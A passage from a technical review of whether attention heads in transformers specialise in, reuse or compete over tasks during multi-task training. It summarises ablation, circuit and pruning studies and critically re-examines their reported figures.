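Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, looked for this division in seven pretrained transformers with 67 to 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on pairs of tasks, and also trained BERT-base on five tasks at once. Besides MultiNLI, the tasks were QQP (whether two questions are duplicates), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question), AG's News (which of four topics a news story is about) and SST-2 (whether a film review is positive). They ranked the heads for each task by the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, but removed the most important 30% (43 of the 144 heads in BERT-base) instead of the least important.

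A fall in accuracy on a task after the removal of its own heads proves little, because those heads may be important for everything. If another task falls less, it may just be less fragile. Neuropsychologists have the same problem with brain injuries, and they look for a double dissociation: removing set A hurts task A more than removing set B does, and the reverse holds for task B. Li and colleagues measure this with a dissociation score. They first express what remains of task i after removing the heads H_j of task j as a share of its full accuracy:

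RP_i(H_j) = accuracy on i without H_j / accuracy on i with all heads

The score for task i is the average share that remains when other tasks' heads are missing, minus the share that remains when its own are missing:

D_i = average over j ≠ i of RP_i(H_j) − RP_i(H_i)

A positive score means the task depends more on its own heads than on the other tasks' heads. Li and colleagues call the specialisation "distinct" if the average score is at least 10%.

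Here are the accuracies for BERT-base trained on all five tasks:

| Heads removed | MultiNLI | QQP | QNLI | AG's News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.91 | 87.64 | 90.26 | 94.50 | 92.05 |
| Random 30% | 80.68 | 85.42 | 85.05 | 93.65 | 91.23 |
| Top 30% for MultiNLI | 58.23 | 71.52 | 61.39 | 91.99 | 85.32 |
| Top 30% for QQP | 62.54 | 69.43 | 60.80 | 91.54 | 85.13 |
| Top 30% for QNLI | 59.29 | 70.96 | 57.50 | 91.88 | 86.35 |
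| Top 30% for AG's News | 65.88 | 76.28 | 69.35 | 80.01 | 85.09 |
| Top 30% for SST-2 | 69.50 | 77.40 | 73.96 | 86.51 | 82.45 |
| Dissociation score, recomputed | 7.24 | 5.26 | 9.83 | 11.08 | 3.28 |

Removing QNLI's own heads lowers its accuracy from 90.26% to 57.50%, which is 63.7% of full accuracy. Removing the other tasks' heads leaves QNLI with an average accuracy of 66.38%, or 73.5% of full accuracy, so the difference is 9.8 percentage points. The paper prints 11.07 for QNLI and 9.84 for AG's News, but these values seem to be swapped, since the accuracies and the pairwise scores in the appendix both give the reverse. The mean difference over the five tasks is about 7.3 percentage points, below the paper's own threshold for distinct specialisation.

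Performance on each task drops most when its own heads are missing. The same holds in the models trained on pairs of tasks, where both scores were positive for every pair and every model. RoBERTa-base averaged 13.4% over the ten pairs, while BERT-base reached 10% in only four of them. Some double dissociations are very slight. In BERT-base trained on MultiNLI and SST-2, the SST-2 score was 0.21%.

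As a control, Li and colleagues froze BERT-base and trained only the output layers. Averaged over the ten pairs, the dissociation score was 6.3 percentage points lower than with full fine-tuning, and only one pair scored above 5%. So most of the specialisation arises during fine-tuning, though part of the gap may exist because a frozen network usually performs worse and has less accuracy to lose.

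The control also can't show that training the tasks *together* divides the heads, because separate training may produce different specialised heads too. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) compares three models fine-tuned separately on code, mathematics and instruction-following. In layers 17 to 31, fine-tuning changed some regions of the attention weights in all three models, while in other regions the changes hardly overlapped. The paper takes this as evidence that some heads are task-specialised and others are general-purpose. The models did not share weights during fine-tuning, so competition between tasks cannot have caused the difference.

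Li and colleagues also found that the more similar two tasks were, the lower their dissociation score. This held for four measures of similarity, one of which compares how well the models' sentence representations predict brain scans of people reading. Input format might have explained the pattern, because pairs that mixed a single-text task with a two-text task had an average score of 12.7%, compared with 3.0% for other pairs. To check, the researchers rebuilt AG's News as a two-text task of deciding whether two stories share a topic. Its score with QNLI, another two-text task, barely changed, from 10.1% to 10.6%, so format seems to matter less than what the tasks require. The link between similarity and low dissociation limits how far specialisation can explain the results of the two-task study, whose tasks are much alike.

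### Heads that several tasks need

The accuracies above also support a rival interpretation, that the tasks mostly depend on the same heads. Removing QNLI's own heads lowers its accuracy from 90.26% to 57.50%. Removing MultiNLI's heads instead lowers it to 61.39%, almost nine-tenths as large a drop, while removing random heads lowers it only to 85.05%.

The two sets share 36 of their 43 heads (83.7%). Across all pairs of tasks, the overlap runs from 58% to 84%, while random sets of this size would share 30%. For every task, removing any other task's top heads lowered performance more than removing random ones. This holds even for sentiment and entailment, which seem to have little in common. Removing SST-2's top heads lowered the MultiNLI score by 14.4 points, while removing random heads lowered it by 3.2.

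Removing 30% of the heads may be too crude a test to reveal a finer division of tasks. QNLI has two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%, and a model that scores 57.50% can barely do the task. If two tasks share many heads and each also has a few of its own, removing the shared heads could bring both tasks close to chance and hide the difference. Li and colleagues note that adjusting the percentage for each pair would give higher scores, and they regard their results as a lower bound.

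AG's News shows the clearest specialisation. Performance on it drops 14.5 points without its own heads, but only about 3 without those of MultiNLI, QQP or QNLI. The results suggest that most tasks depend on a large shared group of heads, while a smaller number of heads each matter mainly for one task.

### Does specialisation help?

To test whether specialisation causes good multi-task performance or only accompanies it, Li and colleagues tried to make heads more specialised. They trained models on GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, and for the last 10% of training let each task update only its own top 30% of heads. All parameters outside the attention heads trained as usual. The average dissociation score and performance both rose in all five models they tested. BERT-base's average on the development sets rose from 82.64 to 83.41, compared with 82.71 when each task updated a random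 30% of heads. The standard deviations were 0.1 to 0.2, so the choice of heads matters.

But the random control is also evidence against the idea that the benefit comes from separating the tasks. Random sets overlap by only 30%, while the important heads in the five-task model overlapped by 58% to 84%. If the GLUE tasks overlap similarly, random assignment separated the tasks more than selecting heads by importance did, yet gained almost nothing. The benefit may come from concentrating the last updates on useful heads, whether or not tasks share them. One could test this by having every task update the same 30% of heads, chosen for their average importance.

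The method helped most on CoLA, a test of grammaticality with 8,551 training examples, where joint training had done the most harm. BERT-large scored 60.5 on CoLA when fine-tuned on it alone, 56.8 after ordinary joint training, and 60.0 with the restricted updates. The corresponding scores for RoBERTa-base were 60.0, 55.3 and 59.9. Across five models the average gain on CoLA was 3.6 points, compared with 0.76 points over all tasks. So a small change late in training to which heads each task may update can undo most of the interference, even in a serious case.

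These results also show that joint training can change scores on individual tasks much more than it changes the average. BERT-large averaged 82.1 with a separate model for each task and 81.9 with ordinary joint training, but its score on RTE, which has a small training set, rose from 70.1 to 79.0. The average barely changed because gains from transfer on some tasks largely offset losses from interference on others.

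The restricted updates also helped the models learn new tasks. After training on four labelled IMDB film reviews, a jointly trained BERT-base reached 72.2% accuracy, and one trained with the restricted updates reached 80.5%. Restricting the updates to randomly chosen heads gave 77.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads. With 32 examples, the advantage over ordinary joint training shrank to 1.2 points.

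The timing of head assignment may matter too. Ticket sharing, which fixes each task's heads from the start, did slightly worse than the late restriction, with a GLUE test average of 80.1 against 80.6 for BERT-base. Li and colleagues suggest that specialisation is too weak at the start of training to show which heads each task will need.

### Finding five heads among a thousand

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for specialised heads in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. These models do every task from a prompt, without fine-tuning for each one. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so testing them one at a time takes 1,024 evaluations. A greedy search, which removes the most important head and then tests all the others again, takes 5,120 evaluations to find five heads. Bair and colleagues removed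 heads in groups instead and needed as few as 100 evaluations.

For mathematics in this model, they drew up 100 random patterns, each of which switches off about 2% of the heads. They balanced the patterns so that every head was off about equally often, in this case about twice. For each pattern they set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and measured accuracy on 100 questions. Then they fitted a linear model:

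y = β₀ + Φx + ε

Here y holds the 100 accuracies, β₀ is the accuracy with no heads removed, and x holds the unknown effect of removing each head. Φ has a row for each pattern, with a 1 for every head that is off and a 0 for every head that is on. The last term, ε, is everything the linear model misses. With 1,024 unknowns and only 100 measurements, many different values of x fit equally well. Lasso regression chooses among them by penalising the total size of the effects:

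minimise (1/2M) ‖y − β₀ − Φx‖² + λ Σ_j |x_j|

M is the number of patterns, and a larger λ sets more of the effects to exactly zero. The researchers removed the five heads with the most negative effects all at once, then tested the model on the full datasets.

The method assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for the task. If k of N heads matter, compressed sensing theory suggests that the number of measurements need only grow like k log(N/k) rather than N. Additivity means that the effect of removing several heads together is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

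The additivity assumption fails when two heads can replace each other, and the method would usually miss such a pair. If each pattern removes 2% of the heads, both heads in a given pair are removed in about one pattern in 2,500. The search therefore tends to select heads that nothing else in the network can replace. But the researchers directly measure the effect of removing the five chosen heads, so that result doesn't depend on either assumption.

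### What five heads do

The table shows the model's original score and the average drop in score after removing the five heads found for each capability. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 of 32.9 (69%) | 6.9 of 32.2 (21%) | 32.7 of 41.6 (79%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 of 65.7 (62%) | 10.4 of 46.2 (23%) | 20.1 of 67.3 (30%) |
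| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 of 78.5 (52%) | 11.7 of 58.4 (20%) | 18.3 of 65.5 (28%) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 of 63.5 (50%) | 49.0 of 53.6 (91%) | 17.4 of 29.2 (60%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 of 82.6 (73%) | 34.9 of 37.6 (93%) | 27.7 of 38.9 (71%) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 of 45.8 (51%) | 36.0 of 36.0 (100%) | 30.1 of 56.6 (53%) |

None of these removals lowered the average on four general tests, including BoolQ, by more than 3.7 points. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 6.0 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MBPP. Mean ablation of the mathematics heads caused a drop of 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 for zero ablation, so zero ablation did not exaggerate the effect much.

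This looks like much sharper specialisation than in BERT. But the general tests are all multiple-choice, while GSM8K and MBPP require a long answer that a single mistake can spoil, so part of the contrast between the two kinds of test may come from this difference in format. A fairer comparison would test the mathematics heads on code and the code heads on mathematics, as a double dissociation requires.

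In Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics depended mainly on two heads, and removing only those two lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Bair and colleagues point out that Nikankin and colleagues had already identified both in a study of arithmetic. One tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. These heads therefore seem to specialise in an operation rather than a whole task, and any task that involves adding two numbers would presumably use them. Consistent with this, removing the five heads found on GSM8K also lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic questions by 60.2 points.

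Some heads matter for almost every task. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a single head in the second layer lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests. Without that head, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and it answered every MBPP question with a function that tests for prime numbers. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and found them in five of the six models, always near the beginning of the network. They excluded universal heads from the lists of task-specific heads, so the results above describe only the specialised part of the network. One universal head attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it does something basic for the whole network.

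A task's specialised heads are necessary for that task but not sufficient. When the researchers kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, performance was "quite poor". This makes it less likely that a joint model contains a separate subnetwork of heads for each task that could do the task by itself, as Micheli and colleagues suggested.

### Do larger models specialise more?

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, perhaps because a larger network can give each head a narrower role. If that is right, specialisation could help explain why joint training seems to reduce performance less in larger models.

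Their own results don't show a steady rise. In the Qwen models, the GSM8K score falls by 31.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 60.5 at 7 billion and 23.3 at 14 billion, and the code score falls most in the smallest model. The 14-billion model had fewer points to lose on GSM8K because it started at only 45.8%, well below the smaller two, but as a share of the original score the falls are still uneven, at 50%, 73% and 51%. In the Llama models, the fall on mathematics grows in points between the smallest model and the next, but shrinks steadily as a share of the original score. The fall on rhyming shrinks on both measures.

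The claim still has some support. Five heads are about 1% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.5% of those in Llama 3.1 8B, so a similar effect in the larger model comes from a smaller fraction of the network. The kind of specialisation may also change with size. In the 1B model, disabling the heads most important for GSM8K lowered accuracy on it from 32.9% to 10.1%, but lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic only from 51.7% to 49.7%. These heads probably help with word problems in some way other than calculating.

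The smaller Llama models also have heads that seem to specialise in a question format. Removing a single head from the 3-billion-parameter model cut its scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on a test of hazardous knowledge to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, while its scores on other tasks hardly changed. Both tests use the same multiple-choice format, and Bair and colleagues found no such head in the 8-billion-parameter model. Specialised heads may therefore match real skills more closely as models get larger, but this rests on comparisons within one family of models.

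### When specialised heads appear

Head specialisation seems to depend on the amount of training data. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found that heads specialised in grammatical relations emerge in BERT as the dataset grows. In a simplified mathematical model of attention, they proved that specialisation appears abruptly once there is enough data, and that under some conditions heads learn stronger features before weaker ones. Heads may therefore never specialise in a task with few examples, which would then have to rely on heads formed during pretraining or by training on a larger task. That would fit the two-task study, in which BoolQ was by far the smaller dataset.

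In large models, specialised parts could come from pretraining or from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: the pretrained model and three with different kinds of post-training. Mathematics depended most on layers 15 and 18 in all four Llama versions, and on layer 23 in all four Qwen versions. Removing these layers lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60–80%. No layer was critical in this way for factual questions.

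Post-training therefore seems not to change which layers are critical. One of the two heads that read numbers in Llama 3.1 8B is also in layer 15, but removing a layer disables its MLP block and all its other heads too. Individual heads could still change their roles within a layer that stays important.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that different heads take on different tasks. They extracted a circuit, a small set of connected components responsible for a behaviour, from Qwen models before and after post-training, and called a head "emergent" if it appeared only in the later circuit. Training on worked solutions, directly or by imitating a stronger model, added many emergent heads, most of which stayed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, added fewer, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell.

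It is much less clear whether the emergent heads do the new reasoning. Removing them from a model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion model, the same kind of removal raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing about ten emergent heads from another 1.5-billion model did bring scores close to zero on many benchmarks. But removing the heads found for trivia questions had the same effect in the first 1.5-billion model, so a collapse may only mean that the model can no longer produce coherent text. The prompts used to find the circuits also differed before and after training, and some emergent heads may respond to the new style of answer.

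Park and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of entity tracking by Prakash and colleagues, in which fine-tuning mainly strengthened existing mechanisms. The two results can both be true if post-training combines old parts in new ways. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found similar behaviour in a small transformer that they had pretrained on simple steps for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning first made the individual steps more reliable and then combined them into larger ones, which let the model solve problems it had rarely solved before. They did not look at heads, but if heads change in a similar way, a new task would start with whatever useful heads pretraining had produced, and any division of labour between heads would come later.

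### What the view predicts

If different heads take on different tasks, removing one task's heads should harm another task little more than removing random heads does. Li and colleagues' results for AG's News nearly fit this prediction, but those for MultiNLI and QNLI are very far from it. Joint training should also make the tasks' rankings of heads less similar. To test this, one could fine-tune the same pretrained network on each task separately and on both together, then compare the overlap between the tasks' most important heads. If joint training works because heads specialise, the overlap should be smaller in the joint model.

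In the two-task study, removing the most important SQuAD 2.0 head improved BoolQ, whereas removing a head that serves only other tasks should leave a task's score unchanged. The same seems to happen in large language models. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that, for a given task, removing a sparse set of heads can significantly improve performance without further training. If those heads are useful for other tasks, then tasks still interfere with each other despite the division of labour.

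The view also makes a prediction that the spare-capacity view does not. Two networks can have the same number of parameters, and so the same capacity, while one has many small attention heads and the other has a few large ones. If tasks avoid interference by using separate heads, joint training should hurt the network with fewer heads more.

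## Third view: tasks reuse the same heads, and may compete for them

The most important heads for different tasks overlap heavily, which fits poorly with the specialisation view but is expected if tasks consist largely of the same basic operations. To answer a question about a paragraph, a model has to find the relevant words, work out which property belongs to which thing (called binding), and copy something into the answer. Many other tasks need the same steps, and a pretrained network already has heads that perform them. On this view, learning a second task mostly means combining existing operations in a new way, which takes little extra capacity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) suggests that this reuse may also help models generalise, since they can apply the same retrieval and binding operations in new contexts.

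Reuse may also have a drawback, because two tasks that depend on the same head compete for it if training on each would change it in a different way.

### Two tasks that copy a word from the prompt

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for reuse. It compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. In the first task, the prompt is an unfinished sentence that mentions Matthew and Robert and stops just before naming the person Robert gave a ring to. The model should continue with "Matthew", and it always gives that name a higher probability than "Robert". In the second task, called Colored Objects, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. The model always answers with one of the three listed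 colours, but it is correct only 49.6% of the time.

The researchers found the circuits by path patching. They ran the model on two prompts with different answers and copied one head's output from one run into the other, while preventing the change from spreading through other heads. They judged how much the head mattered by how much this changed the model's preference between the two answers. They started with the heads that affect the output directly, then searched for the heads that affect those, and so on backwards through the network.

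Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word ("Robert" in one, "pencil" in the other) and end with mover heads, which copy whatever word they attend to into the output. The circuits differ in the middle. For names, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a "negative" mover head directly lowers that name's score. For colours, three other heads collect information about the object in the question and steer the mover heads towards its colour. When the researchers stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

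Together, the two circuits contain 32 different heads, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share only about two heads.

Merullo and his co-authors then used the name circuit to repair the colour circuit. The inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the listed colours, which gave the mover heads no useful signal. When the researchers forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

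This repair requires knowing the right answer, so it could not improve the model in practice. Some of the gain is also unsurprising, because the negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Pointing it at the wrong colours was enough to raise accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads is a better test, because they work mainly through the mover heads. This raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. A mechanism that the model uses for names can therefore work for colours if it receives the right input.

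### How far the overlap extends

The figure of 78% is probably not typical, because the researchers chose the colour task after noticing that its solution resembled the one for names. They also traced two less similar tasks in the same model. One was to complete a range of years so that the end comes after the start. Only 17% of the components in its circuit were also in the name circuit, and 22% were in the colour circuit. The other was to name a country's capital, and 25% of its components were in both earlier circuits. Both of these tasks rely much more on MLP blocks. But four of the seven mover heads for capitals were shared, so the tasks seem to share more in how they produce an answer than in how they find it.

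The heads used for the name and colour tasks overlapped less in larger GPT-2 models. Merullo and colleagues made a preliminary comparison of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output in each task. Five of the ten were the same in GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, and none were the same in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200. Four of the top heads for names in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on the colour task, but other heads mattered more there. The researchers suggest that a larger network has more ways to reach the same answer.

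This weakens the reuse view as an explanation of capacity. If a large model does the same operation with different heads for different tasks, sharing the method saves no heads, though the tasks are also less likely to compete for them.

Recent results are similarly mixed. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that searches on different relation tasks select different sets of heads, but that these sets repeatedly contain a common component that also works on other tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between two tasks with yes/no answers. It warns that the heads may be shared because both tasks produce the same kind of answer, rather than because the model weighs evidence in the same way. The comparison of names and colours has this problem too, since both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt.

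### Heads for learning from examples

Through in-context learning, large language models can do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. If the same small group of heads makes this possible for every task, then tasks reuse heads on a large scale.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads are responsible for in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to the word that followed it. Later work identified another candidate, the function-vector head, whose output carries a compact representation of the task that the examples in the prompt demonstrate.

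Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how far this restored the right answer:

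S(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā_t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, ā_t is the average output of head a on task t, and f(·)[y] is the model's score for the right answer y. A high S(a) means that the head's average output carries information about which task to do, which the rest of the network can use.

They scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others, using mean ablation. Removing the top function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on the 19 test tasks, especially in the larger models. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were kept. So heads chosen on one set of tasks were important for another, as the reuse view predicts. The test was not fully independent, because four of the 19 tasks were variations on tasks from the original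 collection.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated these ablations in three models of about 3 billion parameters and again found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from examples. Induction heads still matter for copying tasks. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on recalling a list in order. Removing 50 induction heads left the model with a 0.28 probability of moving on to the correct next item, compared with 0.90 after removing 50 random heads.

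Function-vector heads identify the task and other heads carry it out. Tasks can share these other heads too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2-2B on two abstract patterns, ABA and ABB. With no examples in the prompt, adding the function vector for the right pattern raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. With nine retrieval heads disabled, accuracy with the same vectors was only 13% and 29%. Both patterns therefore depend on the same few heads to produce the answer.

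Some heads are also reused during pretraining. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change their role later. They suggest that the simpler induction mechanism makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

### One head, several roles

A head that several tasks use may do something different for each. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output, when converted into words, describes the task. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Similar tasks share many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often use different ones. On average, 73% of these heads are the same for a given task whether the prompt describes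 the task or gives examples of it.

Context can also change what a shared head responds to. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five models the same three facts about which points in a diagram are connected, and varied only the question. In all five, this changed how strongly the same heads influenced later parts of the network. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they also added to the residual stream a vector that represented the switch from one question to another. The same heads then began to respond to a different fact, even though the written instruction had not changed. Tasks can therefore use the same head for different purposes, as long as earlier parts of the network can change what it responds to.

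Redirection doesn't always work. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which had to infer a numerical rule from four examples. Some task-sensitive heads supported the right answer, while others, which Wang calls cancellers, opposed it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and task. But removing one group of cancellers from the smallest model made the right answer much less likely when the task was to find antonyms. Before any heads were removed, the models scored only 55–61% on number-rule questions with two possible answers, so the cancellers may matter less in a model that has mastered the task. Still, the same heads helped one task and hurt another, like the head in the two-task study that helped SQuAD 2.0 and hurt BoolQ.

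### The stem cell hypothesis

He and Choi (2021), in *The Stem Cell Hypothesis*, make the strongest case that shared heads lead to competition. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five linguistic tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding named entities such as people and places, identifying which word depends on which (dependencies), grouping words into phrases (constituents), and finding who did what to whom (semantic roles). They trained one model per task and one on all five, with a separate output layer for each task. The table gives test scores, with standard deviations over three runs, and the share of heads left after pruning each single-task model.

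| Task | Trained alone | Trained jointly | Change | Heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 98.32 ± 0.02 | 98.25 ± 0.01 | −0.07 | 40.5% |
| Named entities | 89.04 ± 0.14 | 88.94 ± 0.10 | −0.10 | 49.8% |
| Dependencies | 94.24 ± 0.03 | 93.84 ± 0.08 | −0.40 | 50.0% |
| Constituents | 94.43 ± 0.03 | 94.10 ± 0.05 | −0.33 | 44.9% |
| Semantic roles | 82.93 ± 0.08 | 82.30 ± 0.13 | −0.63 | 53.2% |

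Joint training lowered all five scores, but never by more than two-thirds of a point. The drop for named entities is within the spread between runs. The other four drops are each at least three times the larger of the two standard deviations, so they are probably real, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

He and Choi state that the model trained on all five tasks did worse than any other combination, but their results contradict this for two tasks. The score for named entities fell to 88.38 when paired with constituents alone, and the score for semantic roles fell to 82.05 when paired with dependencies alone. Both scores are lower than with all five tasks, so interference does not always increase with the number of tasks.

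#### Learned gates

To find out which heads each task needs, He and Choi used the same kind of gates as Voita and colleagues, but trained them during fine-tuning itself rather than afterwards. Each gate z has one trainable number α. At each training step, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

g = sigmoid(log u − log(1 − u) + α)

z = min(1, max(0, g(r − l) + l))

with l slightly below 0 and r slightly above 1. The first line gives a value between 0 and 1, and the second stretches the range a little beyond both ends and cuts off the excess, which is how a gate can come out at exactly 0 or 1. The probability of an open gate, which the method penalises, works out as sigmoid(α − log(−l/r)).

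The single-task models kept 41% to 53% of their heads after this pruning and scored within 0.2 points of the full models. The jointly trained model kept 50.7% of its heads and did slightly better than the unpruned joint model on four of the five tasks.

#### Counting the heads

The five shares add up to 238%, so the sets must overlap, and the average head belongs to about 2.4 of them. Since no head can belong to more than five, at least 13% of the heads must be in three or more.

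This argument is weaker than it seems, because random sets of these sizes would overlap too. For some pairs, such as parts of speech and constituents, the shares add up to less than 100%, so the two sets need not overlap. The joint model is better evidence, because 51% of the heads were enough for all five tasks together. If the five sets were independent, they would together have included about 96% of the heads.

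The share of heads each task keeps also depends on the pruning method. A heavier penalty would close more gates, and if every task kept less than 20% of the heads, the five sets would not have to overlap. When He and Choi fine-tuned first and pruned afterwards, the tasks kept between 45% and 82%. So the figure of about half depends partly on the penalty, and the joint model may have kept about half its heads for the same reason.

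To measure how similar the sets are, the researchers also averaged each gate's openness over three runs and correlated the averages between models across all 144 heads. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 between pairs of single-task models, and from 0.67 to 0.84 between a single-task model and the joint one. These are much higher than independent choices would produce. However, all the tasks mostly kept heads in layers 5 to 8, and this shared preference would produce a fairly high correlation even if the tasks used different heads within those layers. Comparing heads within each layer would show whether the tasks share the same heads or only the same layers.

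#### What happens to the shared heads

He and Choi conclude that some heads are like stem cells. Pretraining makes these heads useful for many tasks, and further training can specialise them for any one task, but it cannot adapt them to several very different tasks at once.

They tested this by measuring how well individual heads distinguish linguistic labels, using simple methods that need no training. For parts of speech, they averaged a head's output over all words with the same label, then assigned each word to the label whose average was most similar to the head's output for that word. For dependencies, they checked whether the word a head attends to most is grammatically linked to the current word.

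Some BERT heads did very well before any fine-tuning. One identified the main word of a sentence 96% of the time. On singular nouns, the best head's score rose from 44% to 91% after training on parts of speech alone, but only to 55% after joint training. Most other parts of speech showed the same pattern, but the differences were much smaller for dependencies and semantic roles.

These results show that joint training makes individual heads less specialised, but not that this harms the model. The best head's score on singular nouns was 37 points lower after joint training than after single-task training, yet the model's overall accuracy on parts of speech was only 0.07 points lower. The joint model must still have the information, presumably spread over several heads or stored in the MLP blocks. There is good evidence for the hypothesis that many tasks favour the same heads, but losses this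 small do not justify its further claim that training cannot adapt these heads to several tasks at once.

### When sharing helps and when it hurts

Overlap in heads doesn't by itself determine whether two tasks help or hurt each other. The effect should depend on whether the tasks would change the shared heads in compatible ways. In BERT, dependencies and semantic roles had the most similar heads of any pair of tasks, with a correlation of 0.91, and training them together lowered the score for semantic roles by 0.88 points. But when He and Choi ran the experiment on RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, pretrained networks with the same number of heads as BERT, adding dependencies raised the score for semantic roles by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Whether the same two tasks compete or support each other can therefore depend on what pretraining has produced.

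The paper states that joint training on all five tasks also did worse than single-task training on every task in these networks, but its table shows gains in five of the 15 comparisons. Named-entity recognition improved in all three networks, and in 15 of its 16 pairings with another task across the four networks. One plausible reason is that most words are not names, so the task provides relatively little training signal of its own and benefits more from features that other tasks improve.

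Competition should also be worse when the input does not indicate the task. In He and Choi's joint model, the encoder processes a sentence once and all five output layers use the same vectors, so a head has to serve every task at once and cannot change its role for each one. In the two-task study, the question shows whether to answer yes or no or to extract a phrase, and in a large language model the prompt describes the task. Such models can redirect a shared head, as in the experiments of Mohapatra and Bassett. The five linguistic tasks are therefore an unusually hard case for sharing, which makes the small losses more striking.

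A prompt can also cause competition by suggesting more than one task. Yang and colleagues describe examples that could pair a product with either its maker or its country. When the model fails on such prompts, the heads for the intended task tend to be only weakly active, and strengthening their output corrects some of the mistakes. The weights don't change here, so the competition is between signals in a single forward pass, unlike interference during training.

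### Removing shared heads

If tasks reuse the same heads, ablating the heads found on one task should harm other tasks nearly as much. The experiments on function-vector heads and Li and colleagues' results for MultiNLI and QNLI fit this prediction. The number of heads needed should also grow much more slowly than the number of tasks. BERT, for example, needed about half its heads for one linguistic task and about half for all five. Under the specialisation view, the number should grow more steadily, because each new task would need its own heads. These predictions apply to shared operations in general, not only to the universal heads that seem necessary for almost any text.

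It is harder to test whether tasks compete for particular heads. Removing a contested head shows that it matters, but not that the tasks would do better if each had its own. A more direct test would be to copy the contested head into an idle position before joint training and let each task update only its own copy. If competition for that head causes the interference, most of the drop in performance should disappear, while copying a random head should make little difference. Something similar is already possible on a larger scale. One of the models Kapl and colleagues studied grows during pretraining by duplicating whole layers, and the copies then train independently. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descend from two early ones.

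## Fourth view: tasks share components but use different directions within them

Ablating a head removes everything it does. If this hurts two tasks, they may depend on the same operation, as in the reuse view, or on separate operations in the same head. The fourth view is that separate operations are common. The vector that a head or MLP block adds to the residual stream can carry several pieces of information at once, each along its own direction, so two tasks can use different directions in the same component's output.

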